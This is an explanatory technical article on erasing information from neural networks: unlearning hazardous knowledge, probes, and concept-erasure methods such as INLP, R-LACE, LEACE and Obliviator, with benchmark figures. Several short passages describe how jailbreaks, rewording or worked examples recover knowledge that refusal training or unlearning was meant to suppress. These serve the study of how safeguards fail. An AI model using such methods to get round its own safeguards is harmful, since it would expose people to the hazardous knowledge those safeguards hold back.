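# Erasing information from neural networks with adversarial perturbations of their internal representations

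## Representations, perturbations and what erasing can mean

A neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of numbers called weights, whose values are set during training. Along the way it produces intermediate lists of numbers, called internal representations, that differ from one input to the next. Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to make a trained network lose particular content, such as a private address or the steps for culturing a dangerous virus, without training a new network from scratch. Some unlearning methods use optimisation to search for a change to the internal representations that destroys one kind of information and disturbs the rest as little as possible. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, a term from earlier work on fooling image classifiers.

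Most of this research concerns large language models. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the practical reasons for unlearning. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users get around the refusals with specially written prompts (jailbreaks). Removing the dangerous text from the training data and retraining is impractical because modern datasets are so large. Unlearning would offer a stronger assurance than refusal training if it actually removed the information. Much of the dispute in the field is about whether it does, which depends on what "removed" means.

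### From text to vectors

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, the embedding, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both kinds of layer as "reading" the current vector by taking a linear projection of it, and "writing" by adding their result back to it. After the last block, an unembedding step turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

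The residual stream is the running vector that the layers read from and add to. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A representation, or activation, is the vector that the network computes at a given layer for a given piece of input. In work on erasure, this usually means the residual stream at one token after one layer.

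Because layers only add to the stream, content stays there until a later layer adds its negative. (Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few neurons and attention heads clear content this way.) For the same reason, an edit at layer 10 can remove only what the first ten layers have added. Layer 11 computes from the edited vector, but its weights are unchanged, and it may add the same content again from other cues, such as a person's name.

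### Concepts as directions

Erasing one thing from a vector requires some idea of where in the vector it sits. The usual starting point is an old observation about word vectors: subtract the vector for "queen" from the one for "king", and the result is close to "man" minus "woman". The difference behaves like an arrow for gender that can be added to other words. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the claim that networks store concepts as directions in activation space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) sets it out in a short formula. At a fixed layer, the representation $h$ of a token is

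$$h = b + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j ,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $v_j$ is a direction of length one that stands for a concept, and $\alpha_j$ tells how strongly that concept is present. If the directions are close to perpendicular, the strength of a concept with direction $v$ is easy to measure, as $\hat\alpha = (h-b)^\top v$. It is just as easy to change. To set the strength to a new value $\alpha'$, add $(\alpha' - \hat\alpha)\,v$ to the representation. If the measured strength is 3 and the aim is 0, subtract three times $v$. Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays exactly where it was, which is what makes the picture so attractive for erasure.

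*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. The strong form is false because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak form has plenty of support. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and amplifying it steered the output toward the bridge. But evidence that one model represents one feature as a direction does not show that the same is true of other features or models.

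Facts about people and places have linear structure only in some cases. According to *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues found that one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) often approximates well the step from a subject to the thing related to it. The survey by Lee and colleagues reports that, in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, linear structure appeared for relations whose two ends often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. A birthplace that the training text mentions only a few times may therefore have no clear direction to delete. Models also seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which further complicates erasure. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls this by its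 usual name, superposition.

Researchers usually test whether a representation carries a property by training a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict the property from the vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but a failed probe doesn't show that it is absent, because the representation may encode it in a different form from the one the probe was trained to read. For example, linear probes trained to tell white stones from black ones in the residual stream of OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

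### Perturbations, budgets and how to find the worst one

A perturbation is a vector $\delta$ added to a representation $h$, so that the next layer receives $h+\delta$ instead of $h$. It is adversarial when it is optimised to raise or lower a specified loss, a number that measures how badly the network does at some task.

The idea began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to a picture that would most increase a classifier's error, and found changes that people could hardly see but that made the network misclassify the picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called these perturbations "small but intentionally worst-case". The size limit matters for erasure too, because a perturbation of unlimited size could overwrite the whole vector with noise,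 which would erase the target along with everything else. The search therefore has a perturbation budget, the largest size that $\delta$ may have, usually a limit $\epsilon$ on its Euclidean length.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent. Starting from a zero or random $\delta$, it repeats three steps while the weights of the network stay fixed:

1. Take a gradient: compute how the loss would change if each number in $\delta$ moved a little.
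2. Move: shift $\delta$ a small distance along the gradient to raise the loss, or against it to lower the loss.
3. Clip back to the budget: if $\delta$ is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it to length $\epsilon$ and keep its direction.

With a budget of 2, for example, a step that leaves $\delta$ with length 2.5 ends with a multiplication by 0.8. For a loss that the search should raise, one round is

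$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta + \eta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right),$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $\eta$ the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ the clipping.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method standard. Their version limited the change to each pixel separately and used only the sign of the gradient. To check how much the result depends on where the search begins, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around a single image. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that the procedure comes near the worst case for small image classifiers, but it does not rule out a rare and much worse perturbation, and it is not direct evidence about language models. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness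 to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied the method to the residual stream and limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

Erasure methods can use perturbations in three ways. They can perturb a representation while the model runs to remove the unwanted information from that vector. They can also use the perturbed representations as training targets, fine-tuning the weights so that the model produces these representations for unwanted texts without further intervention, as in representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Finally, they can apply perturbations during training that push the model toward the unwanted output, while adjusting the weights to resist them, as in latent adversarial training.

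### Three things that "erased" can mean

Suppose that a language model has learned about Nora Pell, an invented novelist born in Valparaíso. *TOFU* (2024), short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of biographies of similarly invented authors, which GPT-4 wrote from attributes such as birthplace and gender. Invented authors are convenient because the model can have learned the facts about them from only one source.

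Someone who reports having erased Pell's birthplace from the model may mean that no probe, a classifier trained on the representations at some layer, can identify "Valparaíso" better than chance. They may also mean that the model never outputs the birthplace, whatever the question, or that no method can recover it from the weights.

Deeb and Roger define the last of these exactly. If unlearning has removed Pell's birthplace, the final weights should not differ predictably from those that the same training and unlearning procedures would have produced had Pell been born in Antwerp. Formally, removal means that the mutual information $I(U(\theta), Y)$ is zero, with $Y$ the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. For example, a model that had lost a novelist's country could still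 guess it from a typically Chilean name.

Each of these conditions can hold without the next. Take a probe that fails at layer 8. The layers up to that point may have done no more than work out that the text is about Pell, and layer 15 may be the one that writes in "Valparaíso". The probe's failure is then quite genuine, and the model still answers the question correctly. The same thing happens when an edit cleans layer 8 and later layers put the content back. (The reverse also occurs: a model trained to decline questions about Pell says nothing, while a probe may read the birthplace without difficulty.)

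A model's weights can also retain information that its outputs don't reveal. Doshi and Stickland (2024, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*) tested two unlearning methods, including RMU, by making simple changes to the questions. Rewording a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. A model's failure to produce an answer therefore shows only that the questions tried so far did not elicit it. Doshi and Stickland then trained the models further on unrelated data, and performance returned almost to its level before unlearning. The unrelated data could not have taught the answers, so the weights must have retained them.

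Erasing information from a model's representations also doesn't guarantee that it is gone from the weights. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, trained linear probes on every layer of models after unlearning hazardous knowledge, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that their method, RMU, does more than hide the information. Deeb and Roger object that jailbreaks still work on RMU models whose probes fail. This is possible because a probe examines only the vectors that certain prompts produce, and the weights can produce different vectors for other prompts.

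Even when information is completely absent from a model's weights, the model can use it if a prompt supplies it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models lacked this knowledge but could use it when it appeared in the prompt. Similarly, a model with no training data about Nora Pell could name Valparaíso after reading a paragraph about her. Models trained on filtered data are the best available reference for real absence, since they show how a network behaves when it never had the information.

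These cases can be described as removal, where the information can no longer be recovered from the model, or suppression, where it is still there but does not reach the output. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) ranks unlearning in three levels, from weakest to strongest: behavioural suppression, weakening of the internal representations, and "true forgetting", defined as equivalence to a model retrained without the unwanted data. It concludes that none of the families of methods it reviews achieves true forgetting. The ranking is a reasonable guide to how hard recovery is, but it can mislead about probes, because a model whose representation looks clean at layer 8 may still answer every question about Pell.

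### What "one sector of activation space" can refer to

A layer's activation space is the set of all vectors the layer could produce. Proposals to confine an erasure to "one sector" of this space are ambiguous because the phrase has no agreed definition.

It can refer to a direction, or to a subspace spanned by a few directions. This reading has some basis in how transformers work, since a single attention head often operates on only 64 or 128 dimensions of the stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, found that models write features into small subspaces that later layers read, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2. It can also refer to a layer, as when an edit changes the stream after layer 8 and nowhere else, although every later layer inherits the change. Or it can refer to a region, meaning the set of vectors produced by certain inputs, such as all texts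 that mention Nora Pell.

An edit can be narrow in one of these senses and broad in another. Deleting a "birthplace" direction from every representation changes only one dimension out of thousands, but it changes it for every text the model reads, including texts about real people. Scrambling the whole vector only for texts about Pell changes every dimension but leaves other texts alone, provided the model can reliably tell which texts are about him.

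### Forget sets, retain sets and the two usual tests

To train or judge an erasure, researchers need a forget set of texts whose content the model should lose and a retain set of texts on which it should stay unchanged. TOFU separates the two cleanly. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which still uses TOFU, reports that it covers 200 authors with 20 questions each, so the smallest standard forget set, 1% of the data, contains two authors and 40 questions.

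Hazardous knowledge is much harder to separate from the knowledge a model should keep. Li and colleagues built their forget set for biology from research papers, and first collected general biology texts as the retain set. Their method worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because retain texts too close to the forget set could teach the model the unlearned material again. But with Wikitext, the retain set no longer marked the boundary between dangerous and ordinary biology.

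Their test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), is the most cited in studies of this kind. It has multiple-choice questions written by experts, 4,157 in an early version and 3,668 in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). According to *ICCU* (2026), 1,273 of these are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. They do not ask for weapons recipes, so that publishing the test would not help an attacker. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks what an attacker would need, but a model with a high score may still be unable to guide anyone through building a weapon.

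Every question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, which is the score to look for after a successful erasure. A score far below that would be suspicious, because a model can consistently avoid the right answers only if it still has some information about which ones are right. A score somewhat above 25% can reflect poorly written wrong options rather than surviving knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that models could answer 405 of the biology questions, almost a third, from the options alone.

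Unlearning researchers run MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) before and after an edit to check whether the model has kept the knowledge it should, and they treat a drop in score as collateral damage. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, which has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Guessing would score 25%. The average score barely reflects damage confined to one subject. If accuracy in one subject fell by 30 points and the other 56 held steady, the average over subjects would fall by about half a point.

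## Perturbing a representation until a property can no longer be read from it

The most direct way to erase information with an adversarial perturbation is to edit the representation while the network runs, without changing the weights. Researchers train a probe to predict some property from the representations, then move each vector until the probe fails. They call this concept erasure. Most of the experiments concern gender or race, because the work grew out of attempts to make automated decisions fairer. For example, a program that sorts job applications should not use the applicant's gender, but a probe can predict gender almost perfectly from a language model's vector for a biography. Biographies also make it easy to measure damage, because each is labeled with the person's profession, which should still be readable after the edit.

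### One step against one probe

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, start from a single gradient step:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\nabla_x L(f(x), z).$$

Here $x$ is the representation, $z$ the true value of the property, $L$ the probe's loss and $\lambda$ a positive step size. The probe $f$ gives each vector a score whose sign indicates which of the property's two values the probe predicts, and a logistic function turns the score into a probability. The step raises the probe's loss and is one round of projected gradient descent without the clipping.

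The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the probe gives to the right answer. It suits erasure badly, because its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L_{CE} = \pm(1-p_t)\,\nabla_x f .$$

The factor in front is 0.4 when the probe gives the correct label a probability of 60%, but only 0.01 when that probability is 99%, so the vectors that carry the property most clearly hardly move.

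A two-dimensional example shows the effect. The probe adds the two coordinates, so its weights are $\theta = (1,1)$, and both vectors in the example belong to the class with positive scores. The vector $(3,1)$ has a score of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98% for that class. A step with $\lambda = 1$ lowers the score only to 3.96, leaving the property almost as readable as before. The vector $(0.3, 0.1)$ has a score of 0.4, and the same step moves it to the wrong side of the boundary, with a score of about −0.4. Moving vectors across the boundary doesn't erase the property either, because if they all change sides, a new probe can still read it by reversing its predictions. Giving every step the same length, as projected gradient descent does, would move the high-scoring vectors further but would still push the borderline ones across.

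An eraser should instead aim for the place where the probe is undecided, at a score of zero. Iterative Gradient-Based Projection (IGBP), the method that Iskander and colleagues propose, replaces cross-entropy with a "projective loss":

$$L_P = \tfrac12\bigl(\log p_t - \log(1-p_t)\bigr)^2 = \tfrac12 f(x)^2 .$$

The two forms are equal because the log-odds of the right answer are the score itself, up to a sign that the square removes. The gradient is now $f(x)\,\nabla_x f$, which grows with the score instead of shrinking. With a step size of $1/\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert^2$, a step that lowers this loss becomes

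$$x_p = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert^2}\,\nabla_x f .$$

The formula no longer contains the true value $z$, so the edit can run on new texts whose labels are unknown.

### The linear case and its side effects

For a linear probe $f(x) = \theta^\top x$, the gradient $\nabla_x f$ is $\theta$ everywhere, and the step turns into

$$x_p = x - \frac{\theta^\top x}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta .$$

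This is the standard formula for orthogonal projection, which maps $x$ to the nearest vector whose score is zero. Multiplying both sides by $\theta^\top$ confirms that the score is zero, because the right-hand side becomes $\theta^\top x - \theta^\top x$.

If $x = (3,1)$ and $\theta = (1,1)$, then $\theta^\top x = 4$ and $\theta^\top\theta = 2$. Their quotient is 2, so the step subtracts $2\cdot(1,1)$ from $x$, giving $(1,-1)$. The probe's score falls from 4 to 0.

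Other parts of the network read the same vector, and the edit may change what they get. A readout along $(1,-1)$ computes $3-1=2$ before the edit and $1+1=2$ after it. It is unaffected because its direction is perpendicular to $\theta$. A readout along $(1,0)$, which just takes the first coordinate, falls from 3 to 1. It may have served a purpose that had nothing to do with the erased property, but its direction overlaps with the probe's. In general, a readout along $w$ changes by

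$$-\frac{\theta^\top x}{\theta^\top\theta}\,w^\top\theta ,$$

so the harm grows with the overlap and with how strongly the vector carried the property. In a network that packs more concepts than dimensions into its vectors, many readouts will overlap with $\theta$ at least a little.

IGBP normally uses a non-linear probe, a small network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Within each region of activation space, the network computes a single linear function, and the gradient gives that function's weights. The step projects the vector onto the hyperplane where this function equals zero. If the projection moves the vector into a different region, the probe's score there may not be exactly zero.

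One step is rarely enough, because a new probe trained on the edited vectors may detect the property elsewhere in them. IGBP therefore trains a new probe after each step and projects again. Iskander and colleagues stopped when a new probe did at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common label, or when accuracy on the main task fell below 98% of its original value. Each new vector must then be projected using every probe in sequence, which slows the model down.

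### Which direction to remove

With linear probes, this loop is the same as Iterative Null-space Projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues published in 2020. Each round of INLP permanently deletes one dimension. INLP often deletes far more dimensions than it needs to, because removing the direction from which a probe best predicts a property is not always the best way to erase that property.

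A small example, devised for a related point in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), shows why. The first coordinate $x_1$ and the property $z$ are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the second coordinate is $x_2 = x_1 + z$. The best linear probe computes $x_2 - x_1$, which equals $z$, so INLP deletes the direction $(-1,1)$. This leaves each vector's component along $(1,1)$, which is proportional to $2x_1 + z$. That component is still higher on average when $z$ is +1, so INLP has to delete it too, leaving nothing. Setting $x_2$ to zero would have erased $z$ in one step and kept all of $x_1$.

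Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search for the right projection directly. They formulate the problem as a minimax game, an optimisation over two quantities with opposite aims:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P_k}\;\sum_{n}\ell\bigl(y_n,\;g^{-1}(\theta^\top P x_n)\bigr).$$

The matrix $P$ is an orthogonal projection that deletes $k$ dimensions, $\theta$ holds the weights of a linear probe, $y_n$ is the property of the $n$-th example, and $g^{-1}$ turns a score into a prediction. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the probe's loss $\ell$ and $P$ to raise it. The method applies the same projection to every vector and limits the number of dimensions deleted, whereas earlier methods limited the length of the perturbation.

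Projections are awkward to optimise because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so an ordinary gradient step leaves the set of projections. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues relax the requirement by allowing any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum, so that a direction can be partly deleted. They alternate between gradient steps on $\theta$ and $P$, and after each round they replace $P$ with the nearest permitted matrix. They call the method R-LACE, for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure.

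In their experiments, they took frozen vectors for a large set of online biographies from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and compressed the vectors to 300 dimensions. A linear probe could predict gender from these with 99.3% accuracy. After R-LACE deleted one dimension, accuracy fell to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting profession hardly changed, from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP needed about 100 deletions to reduce gender accuracy to a similar level, and profession accuracy dropped to 71.9%.

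They also applied R-LACE to the raw pixels of small photographs of faces, where the edit is visible. To prevent a linear classifier from identifying who wore glasses, the projection drew something like sunglasses on every face. This erased the information by making the faces look alike in that respect, even though signs of glasses remained in the pictures.

### LEACE: an exact condition and a formula

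Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess, one that ignores the vector, if and only if the vectors of every class have the same mean. This holds for every convex loss, including the ones in common use.

A linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. If the loss is convex, the probe's expected loss over the class is at least its loss at that average output. A probe therefore does no better than it would if every vector sat exactly at its class mean. If the class means are all equal, its output would then be the same for every class, so it can't beat a constant guess. Conversely, if two means differ, adding a small linear term along their difference to a constant guess lowers its cross-entropy. Equal class means are equivalent to zero covariance between every coordinate and every class label, which one can compute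 from data without training a probe.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses this to write the edit down as a formula:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all vectors. $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that, after rescaling, correlate with the property. The formula centres and rescales the vector, isolates the part that correlates with the property, scales that part back and subtracts it from the original vector. Computing it took about a hundredth as long as running R-LACE.

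Among all affine edits that give the classes equal means, this one has the smallest average squared distance between the edited vectors and the originals. This holds for every distance that comes from an inner product, including Euclidean distance, so the best edit does not depend on how much weight each dimension gets. In the example with $x_2 = x_1 + z$, a plain projection that sets $x_2$ to zero moves the vectors by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces $x_2$ with $x_1$, which serves as a partial reconstruction of $x_2$. This also erases $z$, since $x_1$ contains no information about it, but the average squared distance is only 1.

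The edit is the smallest only on average over the data, so particular vectors may move a long way. It is also the smallest only among affine edits that do not use the true label, and Belrose and colleagues give a second formula that makes still smaller changes when the label is available. Most importantly, "smallest" refers only to distance, and a short move along a direction that later layers depend on can do more harm than a long move along one that they ignore.

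Still, small edits help. To erase parts of speech (18 categories such as noun and verb) from one layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a probe could still do better than guessing. On the biographies, LEACE lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and colleagues also compared how often the profession classifier was right about the men and the women in each profession, and found that the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. The theorem does not rule this out, because it equalises the average vectors for men and women over all biographies, while the gap compares men and women within each profession.

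### What non-linear probes still find

Two groups can have equal means and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that along some axis the vectors of one group lie at −2 and 2, and those of the other at −1 and 1. Both means are zero, so no linear probe can separate the groups, but squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly.

Real representations contain plenty of such structure. After R-LACE had reduced linear probes to chance accuracy on word vectors, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues could still predict gender with more than 90% accuracy using two kinds of non-linear classifier. They advise passing the edited vectors only to a linear component, such as the last layer of a network. This is sensible for a classifier with one linear layer on top, but it doesn't help with an edit in the middle of a language model, because all the following blocks contain non-linear layers.

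*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extends the minimax game to non-linear structure by using kernels, which are similarity functions that act as inner products in a larger feature space. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for instance, adds the squares and products of the coordinates as features. A projection in the larger space corresponds to a non-linear change in the original one, and the method trains a small network to map the result back to the original space.

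The edit prevented probes that used the same kernel from recovering gender, but probes with other kernels could still recover it. This would be expected if each kernel covers only some of the differences between the groups. For example, an edit that equalises the averages of the groups' squared values can miss a difference in their cubed values. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues concluded that exhaustive non-linear erasure remained an open problem.

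Iskander and colleagues compared all of these approaches, except LEACE, on GloVe, an older set of word embeddings with one fixed vector per word. They ranked the 150,000 most common words along the direction from "she" to "he" and kept the 7,500 at each end as the female-biased and male-biased groups. After each edit, they trained new probes to predict a word's group and called the probes' accuracy "leakage". Because the groups are the same size, chance accuracy is about 50%.

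| Method | Leakage, linear probe | Leakage, non-linear probe | Agreement with human similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 100% | 0.400 |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% | 0.389 |
| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% | 0.389 |
| Kernel method | 60.0% | 96.2% | 0.393 |
| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% | 0.387 |

All four methods bring linear probes close to chance, but only IGBP greatly lowers the accuracy of the non-linear probe. The test is reasonably fair to the other methods because this probe was a support vector machine (a classifier that compares new vectors with stored examples), whereas small networks guided IGBP's edits. After IGBP, the non-linear probe's accuracy of 69.9% is still about 20 points above chance, so much of the information survived.

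The last column gives the correlation between the similarity of the word vectors and people's similarity ratings for the word pairs in SimLex-999. IGBP reduced this correlation by 0.013, slightly more than the other methods did, but none of the reductions is large. However, the test would barely show damage to a few gender-related meanings, because the correlation was only 0.4 to begin with and most of the word pairs have nothing to do with gender.

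The biographies give a better idea of how much erasure harms profession prediction. IGBP reduced a non-linear probe's accuracy on gender from 99.3% to 69.7%. Non-linear erasure to this level lowered profession accuracy only slightly, from 79.9% to 78.8%. In the same test, INLP left the gender probe at 95.8% and lowered profession accuracy by more than 4 points.

### Why a defeated probe proves little

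Before these methods, the common way to remove a property was to train the network against a probe. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the main technique, gradient reversal, in 2015. During fine-tuning, a probe learns to predict the unwanted property from the representation, while another classifier learns the main task. The procedure flips the sign of the probe's gradient as it passes back into the network. Training therefore adjusts the network's weights to make the probe worse while improving performance on the main task. Unlike the other methods in this section, gradient reversal changes the weights and needs no edit at run time.

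When Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in this way to predict professions, gender could still be read from its representations. The probe used during training ended close to random guessing about gender, but new probes trained on the finished representations predicted it with over 99% accuracy, whether the original probe had been linear or a small network. For BERT fine-tuned without any attempt at erasure, the accuracy was 96.9%. According to Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, Elazar and Goldberg had observed the same problem in 2018, though to a lesser degree.

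The two-dimensional example suggests how this can happen. Suppose the probe in the loop currently uses the direction $(1,1)$. The network can make this probe inaccurate by shifting the gender signal to $(1,-1)$, a direction that does not affect the probe's score. By the time the probe has adapted, the signal may have moved again. Training can end with a probe that does no better than chance even though the representation has lost no information. INLP and IGBP avoid this particular failure because they keep the vectors fixed while training each new probe from scratch.

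A probe can also fail because it is hard to train. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that one of their own simplified erasers, a network with four hidden layers, left small neural-network probes at chance, while a support vector machine still reached about 80% accuracy on the same vectors. When they compressed the vectors to fewer dimensions and trained the neural-network probes again, these reached a similar accuracy, so the eraser had scrambled the information without removing it. They point out that a fixed function that only shuffles the vectors of two groups among each other may be reversible, and that true erasure requires the two distributions to overlap.

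### Matching whole distributions

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) explicitly aims for that overlap with a method called density matching. LEACE only makes the means of the edited vectors for men and women equal, while density matching tries to make their whole distributions the same. If the distributions match exactly, no probe of any kind can tell the two groups apart.

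Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, looks for an orthogonal projection that keeps $r$ dimensions and minimises a distance between the two distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy. The estimate of this distance is the average similarity between pairs of vectors within the first group, plus the same average for the second group, minus twice the average similarity between vectors from different groups. If the groups are thoroughly mixed, two vectors from different groups are as similar on average as two from the same group, and the result is zero. With the Gaussian similarity function they use, the true distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. The search works best after a version of LEACE has removed the strong linear signal.

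The number $r$ sets the balance between protection and usefulness. On BERT's 768-dimensional representations of biographies, a non-linear probe predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy before the edit, compared with 53.5% by chance. Keeping 50 dimensions reduced the probe's accuracy to 54.1%, but accuracy on profession also fell, from 80.0% to 54.1%. Always guessing the most common profession would have given 33.5%. Keeping 150 dimensions instead of 50 raised the gender probe's accuracy by 1.8 points, to 55.9%, and profession accuracy by 11.4 points, to 65.5%.

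On the same kind of data, IGBP lowered the gender probe's accuracy to 70% and lost about one point of profession accuracy, while density matching lowered it to 56% and lost about 14 points. This suggests that profession accuracy falls more steeply as the last of the gender information is removed. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different probes and different splits of the data.

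Part of the loss occurs because a projection can only keep or drop whole dimensions. Saillenfest and Lemberger also tried to erase race from vectors of tweets, using the writer's dialect as a stand-in for race, while preserving whether the tweet was happy or sad. Density matching reduced the race probe's accuracy from 88.0% to 57.2%, but sentiment accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two earlier methods that edit the vectors with a neural network, FaRM and KRaM, did better on both, with 53.7% for race and 73.9% for sentiment. The projection did better on word vectors. It reduced the accuracy of a binary gender probe from 100% to 51.8%, while agreement with human similarity ratings, on a different list of word pairs from SimLex, fell from 0.70 to 0.64. With KRaM, the probe's accuracy was 53.7% and the agreement was 0.58.

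### The cost of the last few points

Akbari and colleagues wanted to measure how usefulness declines throughout erasure. Their method, Obliviator, trains a small network over many rounds to replace each representation with a new vector. It minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which adds up the squared correlations between smooth functions of the new vector and smooth functions of the unwanted label. With suitable kernels, the total is zero only if the vector and the label are statistically independent. The loss also rewards dependence on the original vector and, where labels for the main task are available, on those labels. Between rounds, Obliviator re-expresses the vectors through functions that correlate with the wanted information but have no measurable correlation with the unwanted label.

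They also used a stricter test than earlier work. For each edit they ran ten non-linear probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines with different settings) and reported the highest accuracy. The best of the earlier methods they tested, which did not include density matching, left accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT had been fine-tuned. Obliviator reduced it to chance in every setting. With Saillenfest and Lemberger's probes, KRaM had come within 3 points of chance on the biographies, so results can depend heavily on the choice of probe.

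On fine-tuned BERT, with profession labels guiding the edit, Obliviator took about five minutes to reduce the gender probe's accuracy from 99.4% to 63%, and another hour and a half to reduce it to chance.

How much usefulness the representation loses in the edit depends heavily on the data. In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly race and sentiment were correlated in a collection of tweets, and erased race until the probe's accuracy fell to 55%. When the two were unrelated, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. In the most skewed version, where writers of African-American English had produced 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

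In such a skewed collection, anyone who knows a tweet's sentiment can guess its dialect correctly 80% of the time, so erasing race thoroughly means erasing sentiment too. If a representation reveals sentiment with accuracy $a$, and mistakes are equally common for both dialects, then it reveals race with an accuracy of at least $0.8a + 0.2(1-a)$. To keep that at or below 55%, $a$ can be no higher than about 58%. If the test tweets had the same skew, this limit would account for almost all of the loss in sentiment accuracy, and no better method could have avoided much of it.

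The loss of profession accuracy also depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues repeated the gender experiment with vectors from newer language models, including Llama 3.2 and a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, and lost less accuracy than with BERT. When they used DeepSeek's vectors and guided the edit with profession labels, the loss was mild even at full erasure. They conclude that the trade-off partly reflects how a particular model mixes information about gender and profession, and not just how the two are correlated in the world. The DeepSeek result depends on having labels for what should survive, but someone who edits a general-purpose language model cannot list all the tasks it should still perform.

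None of this guarantees protection against every non-linear probe. Full statistical independence between the representation and the property would, but Obliviator only estimates independence, using a finite sample and approximate kernels, and Akbari and colleagues describe a theoretical guarantee as an open problem. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no feasible edit can stop all non-linear probes without destroying much else in the vectors, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, a representation might contain the property in encrypted form, and an editor who cannot decrypt it cannot remove it selectively.

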